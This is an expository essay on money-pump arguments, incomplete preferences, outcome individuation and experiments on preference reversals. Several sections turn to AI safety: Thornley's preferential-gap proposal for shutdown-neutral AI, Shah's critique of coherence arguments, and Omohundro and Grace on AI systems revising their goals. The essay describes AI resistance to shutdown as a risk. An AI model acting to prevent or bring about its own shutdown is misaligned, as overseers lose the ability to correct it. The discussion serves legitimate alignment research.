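Thornley replies to these pumps with a rule for later choices. If Irene has turned down an option, she will not later choose anything she likes less than that option. In Chang's pump, she may swap the job at home for the job abroad, but she will not then accept the job at home less $50. In the Precaution Money Pump, she may refuse to pay $50, but she will then also refuse to pay $100 and will end up with either A or B for free.

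Thornley also argues that the rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the decision tree, and she uses foresight. Suppose she turned down A and now faces a choice between C and D. The rule excludes C because she prefers A to C, so she must choose D. This would go against a preference only if she preferred C to D. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to D. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and she would have kept A.

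The rule therefore requires much less than the policy that protected Tom from the coin-toss pump. A resolute Tom turns down a million dollars that he wants, whereas Irene only chooses between options that she doesn't rank.

Gustafsson considers a similar idea, on which Irene reasons at node 2 that her first choice was rational only if she now keeps B. He rejects it because A is no longer available at node 2, and her having turned it down is a sunk cost. Thornley avoids this objection because he doesn't have to claim that taking A⁻ has become irrational. By Decision-Tree Separability, neither option at node 2 is irrational, so Irene does nothing wrong if she always keeps B. She breaks only the rule of precaution, at node 1, and the case for that rule is doubtful.

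Irene's past choices still affect what she may do now. A friend with the same preferences who has never turned down A may take either B or A⁻, while Irene must take B. Since neither woman acts against a preference, this difference is much easier to accept than the one between Tom and his twin. But Irene does have to remember what she has turned down.

Read literally, the rule can exclude every available option when something unexpected happens. Suppose Irene takes the job abroad and the employer goes bankrupt, so that she must choose between A⁻ and no job. She likes both less than the job she turned down, so the rule excludes both, although she should obviously take A⁻.

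### A theorem about agents with gaps

Thornley is interested in gaps because AI researchers would like to build a capable system that does not resist being shut down. A system with complete preferences will usually prefer either a long run or a short one, and so have a reason to prevent shutdown or to bring it about. Exact indifference would help only until a small change made one of the two slightly better. Thornley proposed giving the system a preferential gap between runs of different lengths, because a gap can survive such changes. His proposal would fail if gaps made a system incompetent, or if the system lost them over time.

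In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen addressed both worries with formal results. The agent's preferences may have gaps and need not be transitive. The only requirement is that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference, so Irene qualifies and Mr. S does not. The agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node it considers the plans acceptable by its current preferences. If there are several, it chooses one that was not already worse than another available plan at an earlier node.

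The second part works like Thornley's rule, but only to break ties. When the foreign employer goes bankrupt, the first part leaves A⁻ as Irene's only option, so she takes it.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with an outcome it would have rejected at the start. It therefore neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. With chance nodes, the result holds for an agent that picks a good plan and sets out on it, provided the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent uses backward induction, the result holds without this condition. But an agent with gaps that uses ordinary backward induction, without the tie-breaking part, can still end up with a dominated outcome.

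These results are consistent with Gustafsson's derivation, which makes precaution a requirement of rationality. Petersen holds that a money pump forces an agent only if the agent's preferences compel each step, and Irene's preferences do not compel her to pay the recruiter.

### Does the gap survive?

An observer might say that Irene no longer has a gap in her preferences, because once she has swapped A for B, she always refuses A⁻, just as she would if she preferred B to it. Over many choices, an agent that follows the rule might come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

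Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it could equally well have set out for the water. Likewise, Irene could have kept A, and in a new situation with only A⁻ and B on offer she might take A⁻. An agent with complete preferences could match her behaviour in one sequence of offers, but not everything she might do across all possible sequences.

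This reply works only if the agent knows what options it may face. Petersen proves that if it does not, its behaviour will always remain incomplete among some sets of options, however many choices it makes. If no new options appear, its preferences do not become more complete.

A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it first picks a plan. Petersen can accept that description, since the agent was free to pick any of several plans. It is less clear whether that freedom is enough for Thornley's purpose, since someone who wants a system to stay neutral about shutdown may not be satisfied if it is neutral only until it makes its first plan.

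### Committees and contracts

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* defends incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but it isn't necessarily exploitable. Wentworth suggests thinking of the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects.

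Such a committee is safe from Chang's pump because it never trades for something it does not prefer. But it misses some gains. Suppose the recruiter will let Irene swap A for B and then swap B for A plus $50. If she trades only for jobs she prefers to her current one, she refuses the first swap because she does not prefer B to A. She keeps A when she could have had A plus $50.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell later argued that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete those preferences. They developed the argument in response to Thornley's proposal about shutdown.

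A two-person household illustrates how this could happen. One member cares only about apples and the other only about oranges, and each can veto any trade. A coin toss will decide which of two offers they receive: four apples in exchange for two of their oranges, or four oranges in exchange for two of their apples. The orange lover would veto the first offer and the apple lover the second, so they would keep what they have. If they sign a contract beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain one piece of their favourite fruit on average. They both sign, and from then on the household trades as if an apple and an orange were worth the same.

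Thornley answered that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent looks at each trade separately and any subagent can veto it. An agent that looks ahead does not need a contract, because it can plan to accept either offer and then carry out that plan, as Petersen's results allow, without changing its preferences.

This is right about preferences, but their incompleteness can make little difference to behaviour. Suppose the household faces a long series of uncertain offers, can choose between plans at random, and judges each plan by the average amount of fruit. The ruler argument that gave the mountaineer her probabilities then shows that if no other plan is better for both members, a plan maximizes some weighted sum of apples and oranges. Whichever such plan the household adopts, it will trade throughout as if it had a fixed exchange rate.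 The gap in its preferences only leaves it free to choose that rate at the start.

### A lottery with no preferred outcome

The household's contract seems sensible because each member would welcome one of the two offers. Lederman considers the same gamble for a single consumer who wants more of both fruits but does not rank either trade against her current holdings. On average the gamble gives her an extra apple and an extra orange, which she would like, but she prefers neither possible outcome to what she has now. Lederman remarks that she will end up with one of those outcomes, not with the lottery itself.

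Lederman states the second thought as a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Hardly anyone would deny this for complete preferences, but Lederman proves that the principle conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps.

The proof starts with a lottery with four equally likely results, and improves two of them.

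| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | +4 apples | −4 apples | +4 oranges | −4 oranges |
| Improved lottery | +4 apples | −4 apples, +4 oranges | +4 oranges | +4 apples, −4 oranges |

Suppose the consumer cares about the average outcome when only one kind of fruit is at stake. She is indifferent between her current holdings and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, and likewise for oranges. By independence, she is also indifferent between her current holdings and the original lottery. The improved lottery replaces two results with better ones, so by independence she prefers it to her current holdings.

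The improved results can also be grouped differently. Results 1 and 4 each give her four apples and, on average, take away two oranges. Results 2 and 3 each give her four oranges and, on average, take away two apples. By independence, the improved lottery is as good as a gamble with an even chance of each of the two trades she could not compare with her current holdings. She must therefore prefer that gamble to what she has, although she prefers neither of its outcomes to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

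The result holds if she has a gap for just one suitable pair of opposite trades between apples and oranges, even if she can compare other such trades. She also doesn't have to be risk-neutral, since Lederman obtains the same conflict from much weaker assumptions about gambles on a single fruit.

Lederman concludes that a theory of incomplete preferences could drop independence, and he constructs a consistent one that keeps Negative Dominance. On that theory, the consumer need not prefer the gamble, so she need not adopt a fixed exchange rate. But Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use a similar principle to argue against many forms of incompleteness in what is good for people or morally better. Their second premise is that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

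One could also reject Negative Dominance. If the consumer accepted the same gamble a thousand times, she would almost certainly finish with many more apples and many more oranges. The principle allows her to prefer the whole series, since some of its outcomes are better than what she has, but not to prefer any single gamble. Someone who thinks that a good policy for a thousand gambles should also be good for one will find this hard to accept.

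### Two sealed envelopes

Gaps also cause trouble when two lotteries offer almost the same chances. Suppose the recruiter tosses a coin to decide which of Irene's contracts goes into the left envelope and which into the right, then adds $50 to the left envelope. Irene may take either one.

The left envelope gives her an even chance of each job with $50 extra, and the right one gives her the same chances without the $50. It seems obvious that she should take the left. But whichever way the coin landed, the left envelope contains one job with $50 and the right contains the other job, and if she could see inside, she would not prefer either to the other.

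Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that Irene must prefer the left envelope because it offers outcomes she prefers, with the same chances. They reject the arguments that appeal to what she would want with full information, or to the idea that only final outcomes ultimately matter. Their conclusion is consistent with Negative Dominance, since a job with $50 extra is better than the same job without it.

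Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), examines the opposing principle that one should not prefer an option to another that never does worse. Before the recruiter adds the $50, the envelopes offer the same chances, so Irene seems indifferent between them. The money improves the left envelope, so by transitivity she should now prefer it to the right one, but the opposing principle forbids this. A defender might deny that she was indifferent at first. But Doody argues that any plausible theory that combines gaps with this principle will violate transitivity, and that the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

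## What counts as the same outcome

Mr. S's preferences form a cycle only if the contract A that he prefers to B is the same outcome as the contract A that he likes less than C. If he could count them as different outcomes, he would have four options in a consistent order. John Broome examined this way of avoiding the cycle in *Weighing Goods* (1991). It affects both routes to expected utility theory, because representation theorems and money pumps both start from a list of outcomes.

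### Maurice's holidays

Broome's Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

The cycle disappears if we distinguish two ways of staying at home:

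home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

The finer description also changes what a money pump shows. Suppose a travel agent makes Maurice the offers in the Upfront Money Pump. He can pay $20 to be left at home in peace. If he refuses, the agent offers him a free trip to Rome, and if he refuses that, a free mountaineering trip. Maurice knows that if he refused Rome, he would accept the mountaineering trip rather than be a coward. He would therefore accept Rome, so he pays the $20.

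He could have had a week at home for free only by turning down the mountains, and then he would have spent it feeling like a coward. So as long as avoiding the invitation isn't also cowardly, the week at home he paid for is one he could not have had for free.

Mr. S can try the same defence. He can say that A⁻ is a worse outcome when he could have kept A, and that he prefers B to this worse outcome, so he refuses to pay the dean. If we accept Maurice's distinction, we need a reason to reject Mr. S's.

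### A utility function for any behaviour

If agents may describe outcomes as finely as they like, the defence always succeeds. A history is a complete record of what happens and what the agent does. For any rule that specifies an action at every point the agent could reach, we can assign a utility of 1 to each history in which every choice follows the rule, and 0 to every other history.

An agent that follows the rule gets an expected utility of 1, however chance events turn out. An agent that has some probability of departing from the rule gets less. Following the rule therefore maximizes expected utility, no matter how foolish the rule is.

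We have to assign utility to the whole history. If we gave a point for each choice that followed the rule and added up the points, an agent might do better by breaking the rule. Suppose the rule tells Mr. S to leave the dean's office after the third trade. He could stay, miss one point, and then collect many more by following the rule when he gets later offers.

If we assign utilities to whole histories, we can give 1 to the history in which Mr. S hands over $20 three times and 0 to every history in which he keeps his money. He then satisfies all four axioms and has lost nothing by the standard of this function. When utilities can be assigned this way, no observed sequence of choices can violate the axioms or count as exploitation.

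The axioms still restrict preferences that nobody can act on. Maurice would have a new cycle if he preferred mountaineering to staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. But he can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson calls such preferences non-practical. We would have to ask Maurice which outcomes he distinguishes to find out whether he has such a cycle, because we could not learn this from his choices.

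### Shah's argument about AI systems

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to criticize the argument that advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility to avoid losses, and will therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out Shah's objection in three steps:

1. Coherence arguments do not exclude any behaviour.
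2. Behaviour that is not directed at a goal is therefore consistent with them.
3. They therefore do not imply goal-directed behaviour.

The standard illustration is a robot that only twitches. It maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot in fact does in each situation. A reader objected that such a robot could still be dangerous, since it might gather resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that this would be true of an agent that tried to twitch as much as possible. But a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator is not trying to do anything, not even to keep itself running. We made up its utility function afterwards to fit its movements.

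Shah also asked what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would imply in a world without chance. Most of the axioms would not apply, and little would remain except that the system ranks outcomes transitively. It would be surprising if we could infer from this alone that the system was a threat.

Shah's argument shows that the theorem implies nothing about a system's behaviour until we add an assumption about what the system cares about. It does not show that AI systems will lack goals, and Shah thinks people are likely to build systems that have them. Yudkowsky replied that training a system by grading its results would eliminate a preference for going round in circles. As another participant answered, this may well be true, but it is an argument for the missing assumption, which does not follow from the theorem.

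### Momentary states and whole histories

One way to supply the assumption is to say that preferences concern states of the world at a time, not whole histories. A reader of Shah's essay thought Yudkowsky had obviously meant this. Yudkowsky's traveller wants to be in one city rather than another. If she could have any preference at all about the order in which she visits them, the example would make no sense, because she might want B at one moment and C at the next, and could then be perfectly rational in paying forever to go from A to B to C and back.

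Shah accepted this, but pointed out that the theorem works for any set of outcomes. Treating outcomes as states of the world is a further assumption, which has to come from intuition or from facts about the system. He also doubted that states would be enough unless they included only the coarse features that people care about. This seems right, because a fully detailed state of the world includes memories and receipts, and so contains a record of much of its history.

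The restriction would also class reasonable people as irrational. The mother in Machina's example cares whether a child won the treat in a fair draw, and most of us care whether someone got their money honestly. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right but the issue is more complex than he suggested, though its author later lost confidence in the two definitions it uses.

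In another forum discussion, one participant argued that, strictly speaking, preferences are always between complete histories of the world. An opponent replied that this would make the money pump argument a simple misunderstanding, since the argument assumes that an agent keeps the same preferences through several trades. He added that nobody ever chooses between two complete histories, and that rationality would require hardly anything of such preferences.

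The first participant answered that people are indifferent between most histories, so we can group those that differ only in ways that do not matter to them. He imagined someone who likes a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. This person keeps returning to the same shirt with less money, but nobody is exploiting him, because he gets the shirt he wants each day.

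Now suppose he has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that day, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He swaps the red ticket for a yellow one and the yellow ticket for a green one, then pays $1 to get the red ticket back. Since he cares only about his money and the colour he wears each day, he ends up with a history he likes less than the one he would have had without trading.

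This answer shows that a money pump can work on preferences over histories. But the pump depends on the stipulation that he cares only about colours and money. If he also cared about which tickets he had held during the week, he could say that the red shirt at the end was not the one he started with. So choosing between states and histories does not settle what counts as the same outcome. We need to know which differences an agent may treat as important.

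### Which differences may count

Broome's rule counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's almost identical Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference treats outcomes x and y as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting x for sure and getting y for sure. If someone could rationally have a preferential gap between x and y but could not rationally prefer either, only Gustafsson's principle would count them as different.

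In Maurice's case, it seems rational to care about being a coward, but to care about which other holiday was on offer only in so far as that makes one a coward. Applying his principle, Gustafsson therefore replaces "home instead of Rome" with "home without being a coward". Maurice could face a choice between this and mountaineering if, for example, he had just returned from a dangerous climb and had nothing left to prove. If he would then rather stay at home, his preferences contain no cycle, but if he would still rather go mountaineering, he has a real cycle, which the travel agent can exploit.

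Gustafsson argues that the coffee drinker can tell one lump of sugar from two indirectly, because a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, while a cup with two tastes the same as a cup with three. This is his reply to the worry that the principle gives contradictory answers about this case. If the drinker must be indifferent between cups he cannot tell apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one and three are different.

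More seriously, both rules require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. The axioms were supposed to let Mr. S want whatever he liked, as long as his preferences fitted together. But to tell whether they fit together, we must first count the outcomes, which requires knowing which differences he is allowed to care about. Broome concluded that there is no stable position on which rationality requires preferences to be coherent and nothing more.

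*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends that position, arguing that standard decision theory assumes a description of the problem that already includes everything relevant to the agent. The theory therefore provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate. On this view, we count outcomes as the same or different according to what Maurice cares about, not what he ought to care about.

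This keeps the theory neutral, but makes it much less useful for criticizing other people. If Mr. S insists that choosing contract A over B is a different outcome from choosing A over C, the theory gives us no grounds to contradict him. We can still use it to criticize Mr. S in the original story, who cares only about rank and salary. By his own account, contract A is the same outcome whatever the alternative, so his preferences do form a cycle.

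Maurice also can't invent a new concern without consequences for his other choices. If he dislikes being a coward, we should expect this to affect what he does when he sees a fight or has to give a speech. The function that gave 1 to a single history has no such consequences, so it explains nothing. How someone acts in these other situations is evidence of whether they are sincere, though it would not refute someone with a very strange but sincere concern.

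### Valuing the feeling of certainty

Tom prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but reverses his preference when both chances are halved. He might explain that he values the feeling of certainty. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* accepts that such feelings are worth something, but claims that they do not fit into expected utility theory, which uses probabilities only to weight utilities.

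That seems too pessimistic, because we can make the feeling part of the outcome. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. The 45 per cent chance of $5 million is then worth 0.54, which is more than 0.5, as Tom's second preference requires. The 90 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 1.08, so his first preference fits these utilities if a minute of calm while he waits for his certain million is worth more than 0.08.

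This description also protects him from the coin-toss pump. If the coin lands heads and he moves the switch to A, he gets both the million and the minute of calm, which together are worth more than 1.08. Before the toss, this plan is therefore worth more than 0.54, so he no longer has a reason to pay a penny to prevent it. He still prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million settled by a single draw, because the draw would give him no calm. The drawback of this defence is that "a 50 per cent chance of $1 million" is no longer a single prospect, because its value depends on when he learns the result.

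Yudkowsky's practical advice still holds after this correction. He asks whether one minute of a pleasant emotion is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. On the numbers above, Tom must value that minute at more than 8 per cent of what the first million would do for him. Yudkowsky thinks such feelings might reasonably decide which stuffed animal to buy, but not what to do when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

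Redescribing the outcome works only if Tom has the feeling. Someone who follows Buchak's theory may feel calm about every gamble and still give extra weight to the worst result. She has no emotion to include in the description of the outcome, so she needs a different defence.

### Enjoying the trades

Someone who pays for a flight abroad and a flight home ends up where she started, but with less money. AI Impacts imagines the airline announcing that it has money-pumped her, which would not worry her because she wanted the trip. If Mr. S likewise enjoys an afternoon of haggling, he ends up with contract A, $60 less and a pleasant afternoon. Because it includes the afternoon, this outcome is not a souring of A, so he has not violated the Principle of Unexploitability.

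Mr. S's preferences among the contracts are still cyclic, however, despite his enjoyment. The dean could make the same offers on a tedious form, and on Gustafsson's view, one possible situation in which Mr. S has to pay for nothing is enough to show that his preferences are irrational.

Mr. S could escape even this if he cared about the pattern of trades for its own sake, whether or not he enjoyed it. For example, he might hate being exploited, and this could lead him to refuse when the dean asks for $20 in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs does not obviously apply, because Mr. S has not lost anything at that stage.

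Gustafsson replies that once Mr. S has refused, the later offers can't exploit him, so he will take B just as before. Since he can foresee that he won't keep A, he should already treat it as lost. This is hard to accept, because Mr. S still has the contract and will lose it only through his own later choice. The case against his preferences also depends on the fact that he could have kept A for free, so it is odd to tell him that he must not care about that.

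Gustafsson can say that the problem with paying is the loss of $20, which Mr. S already dislikes, whether or not he also dislikes being exploited. But Mr. S may dislike being exploited too, and another man may want to go round the whole circle of contracts and think $60 a fair price for it. To show that either man is irrational, Gustafsson has to argue that nobody should care about such things, which is an objection to their tastes.

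## Whether exploitable agents lose in practice

Some writers also predict that agents with exploitable preferences will lose money or other resources, and that these losses will either make them change or drive them out. Unlike Gustafsson's case against Mr. S, this prediction depends on such agents actually meeting someone like the dean. Cyclic preferences could be irrational even if the prediction is false, and its truth wouldn't show that they are irrational, since a reasonable taste can also be expensive.

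To assess whether exploitable agents lose in practice, we need to know whether people keep exploitable preferences when they think carefully, whether anyone takes their money, and whether they then change their preferences.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff, one safe and the other a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, which is worth $3.95 on average. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, which is worth $3.94.

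Under expected utility theory, someone who chooses the safe bet should also ask at least as much money for it as for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected many people to ask more for the long shot. They thought people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it down too little, but have no such starting point when they compare two bets and give more weight to the chances of winning.

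In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets and, after an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen a safe bet over a long shot, 127 of them asked more for the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students rated their preference for the bet they chose as just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so indifference does not explain the result.

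In the second experiment, students gave buying prices instead. Reversals were less common, though 46 of the 66 students made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. These reversals are weaker evidence against the theory, because someone who pays for a bet is poorer when she plays it, which can change how she values the prizes.

The third experiment used real money and only 14 students. Each student chose three times from each pair, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the last choice, and then set selling prices three times. A roulette wheel determined an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he received the offer, and otherwise he played the bet. He therefore did best to name exactly what the bet was worth to him, since a higher price might lose him an offer he preferred to the bet. Six students reversed every time they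 chose the safe bet, and five others did so sometimes. Overall, 32 per cent of the responses were reversals in the predicted direction and 5 per cent in the opposite direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that no error rates would fit this pattern if each student had a single ranking and merely made mistakes in reporting it.

They then interviewed the eleven students who had reversed. One transcript shows Lichtenstein talking a student through a money pump. The student preferred a bet that was almost certain to win 400 points to one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, but priced the first at 400 points and the second at 550. She proposed that he buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell her the safe bet for 401, so that he would lose 149 points each round. He agreed that each step was reasonable, and remarked before she had finished that he was losing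 money.

The student saw the problem but couldn't find a repair he liked. He could have lowered his price for the long shot to 399 points, but he thought it was worth more. He could have chosen the long shot over the safe bet, but he would have been less happy playing it. He said he might change something if he had more time to think.

Six of the eleven students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. Nobody lost points in these interviews. The pump also relies on a student being willing to buy a bet at the price he would sell it for. People usually ask more for a bet than they would pay, so some people whose preferences reverse might refuse the first trade.

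A reversal between choices and prices also differs from a cycle in choices alone, like Mr. S's. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, looked for cycles that two theories of Allais's paradox predict. They presented the same choices more than once to estimate how often people made mistakes. Few people repeated an intransitive pattern, and the results were consistent with everyone having transitive preferences. So people can be inconsistent across two ways of expressing a preference without having cycles in either one.

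### Learning from a loss

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) used a real money pump to test how people respond to losing money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe the design in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Participants whose choices and prices were inconsistent had to make cycles of trades that lost them money. They then faced the same bets again, and lost more money each time their preferences reversed. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and did so with new bets too.

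Later experiments extended this result. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that people who had been through a money pump made fewer reversals even in hypothetical choices about outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because they put lower prices on the long shots. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found similar effects when they explained the pump with examples instead of taking anyone's money. Participants also tended to value other unlikely prizes less afterwards, including prizes that had nothing to do with a reversal.

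These results support the idea that people will correct exploitable preferences once they understand the problem. But an explanation can have this effect even when people haven't lost anything, and the correction may go further than consistency requires. The participants also lowered their prices for unlikely prizes elsewhere, although consistency gave them no reason to do so.

The participants also had no way to avoid the trades. Loomes and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, people rarely meet such an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick. They suggest that people usually protect themselves from tricksters with a simple rule, such as ignoring strangers who make offers at the door. Someone who follows that rule can keep inconsistent preferences for life without losing money because of them.

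Ordinary markets might still correct people more gradually. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to Ruth, but she carelessly bids $7 for it in an auction. If the price turns out to be $6, she buys the mug, regrets it and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $9, she buys nothing and loses nothing by her mistake. On this account, repeated trading corrects only the errors that lead to a bad purchase or a missed bargain. Market prices could eventually reflect sensible valuations even though many traders still had mistaken ones.

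Some experiments found that reversals became less common as people took part in repeated auctions. Loomes and colleagues warn that the participants may have been copying prices. In the usual design, the seller with the lowest asking price sells her bet at the second-lowest asking price. With more than three sellers, this is below the typical asking price, so people who take the market price as a cue will ask for less in the next round. Prices for long shots have more room to fall than prices for safe bets, so reversals can disappear even if nobody has noticed an inconsistency.

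When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to control for this effect, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decline. They conclude that market experience doesn't remove every inconsistency, even among the traders whose bids determine the price.

### How much could an arbitrageur take?

Shopping records give another way to study exposure to money pumps, on a much larger scale. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an index of how much an arbitrageur could take from a shopper as a share of what she spent. For a cycle of purchases in which she bought basket x₁ at prices p₁, basket x₂ at prices p₂, and so on, the index is

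Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the basket after the last is the first. A cycle counts only if it violates Afriat's condition, which means that each time she could have afforded the next basket in the cycle, and at least once it would have cost her less.

The shopper with two baskets spent $19 on purchases that would have cost $15 with the days swapped, so her index is 4/19, or about 21 per cent. More purchases can produce several cycles. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three, which we can put in dollars.

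| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $11 | $8 | $15 | Basket 1 |
| Day 2 | $7 | $9 | $8 | Basket 2 |
| Day 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 | Basket 3 |

On days 1 and 2, the shopper spent $20 on baskets that would have cost $15 in the other order, so the index for this cycle is 25 per cent. On days 2 and 3, swapping the baskets would have saved her $3 of the $24 she spent, or 12.5 per cent. If she had bought basket 2 on day 1, basket 3 on day 2 and basket 1 on day 3, she would have spent $28 instead of $35, so the index for the three-day cycle is 20 per cent. Days 1 and 3 do not form a cycle, because she could not have bought basket 3 with the $11 she spent on day 1. The mean of the three figures is about 19 per cent.

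Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households violated Afriat's condition at least once. The average index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213. It was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

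The index measures only how exposed a household is to an arbitrageur who knows its purchases in advance and can supply all its groceries. It does not show that anyone took $12.80 from these households. Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur a fictional character and take no position on whether real arbitrageurs would drive such consumers out of the market.

Some of the exposure may also come from errors in the data. The records gave the shelf price of each product, but some shoppers used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts could explain the violations, and could not reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. But they acknowledge that their test rejects this hypothesis too seldom. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period.

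The number of households with violations is also hard to interpret. When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among products at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the condition in an average run. Real households violated it about a hundred times as often, although they presumably chose more carefully than the simulated shoppers.

The index also depends on how one adds up the waste. An older measure of Afriat's is the amount of waste we would have to overlook to break a cycle at its weakest link. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which this amount is negligible, but an arbitrageur could take almost everything the shopper spent. Lanier and colleagues prefer to total what an arbitrageur could extract over the whole period rather than average over cycles. They also count opportunities that do not violate Afriat's condition.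 Ana, who bought fish one week and soup the next, has an index of zero, but by their measure she could lose $1.

The average is also difficult to calculate. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment with the same title, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that finding the exact mean or median is computationally hard.

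Kader's September 2026 paper offers a way to estimate the mean from a sample of cycles. The method puts a household's periods in a random order. Every pair of periods gives a cycle, and so does every longer run of neighbouring periods, with the last linked back to the first. For 26 periods, this gives 625 cycles. Every ordering includes every pair, but only about one in 217 includes a given cycle of three, so the method weights each cycle to correct for how rarely it appears. It then takes the weighted average of the index over the cycles that violate Afriat's condition. As the number of random orderings grows, the estimate converges on the true mean.

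Kader estimated a mean index of 6.07 per cent using an average of about 1,200 orderings per household. The estimate from short cycles alone was 6.10 per cent, so Kader concludes that leaving out the longer cycles makes almost no difference.

The sample could agree with the short-cycle figure simply because it consists almost entirely of short cycles. By Kader's formula, a given cycle of ten periods appears in about one ordering in 113 billion. Even if a household had a million violations of that length, 1,200 orderings would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. Kader recognizes that the method would need an impractical number of orderings if all the violations were in very long cycles, but the same problem arises if long violations greatly outnumber short ones. Kader also reports that the estimates were exactly right for 75 households whose true mean is known. However,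 the true mean is known for these households because all of a household's violations have the same index, so any sample of them would have given the right answer.

### Would AI systems repair themselves?

The people in these experiments could not rewrite their preferences directly, but an AI system might be able to. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would have a reason to find and remove circular preferences, like those of his traveller who drove in a circle between three cities, because it could then better achieve its goals.

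In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a cautious version of this prediction against Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that these choices maximize, but if the assistant wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing and has a reason to change.

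Grace compares this to two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their disagreement and drive off. Similarly, what a system does next may depend on whether its motives conflict, even if its behaviour so far is consistent with both possibilities.

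The pressure to change could come from the system itself, from the people or training process that shaped it, or from competition with more consistent systems. Grace also expects the changes to make a system pursue its goals more effectively, since it will no longer work against itself. A company that changes its plans with each new chief executive, and replaces them often, gets less done than one that sticks to any one of those plans.

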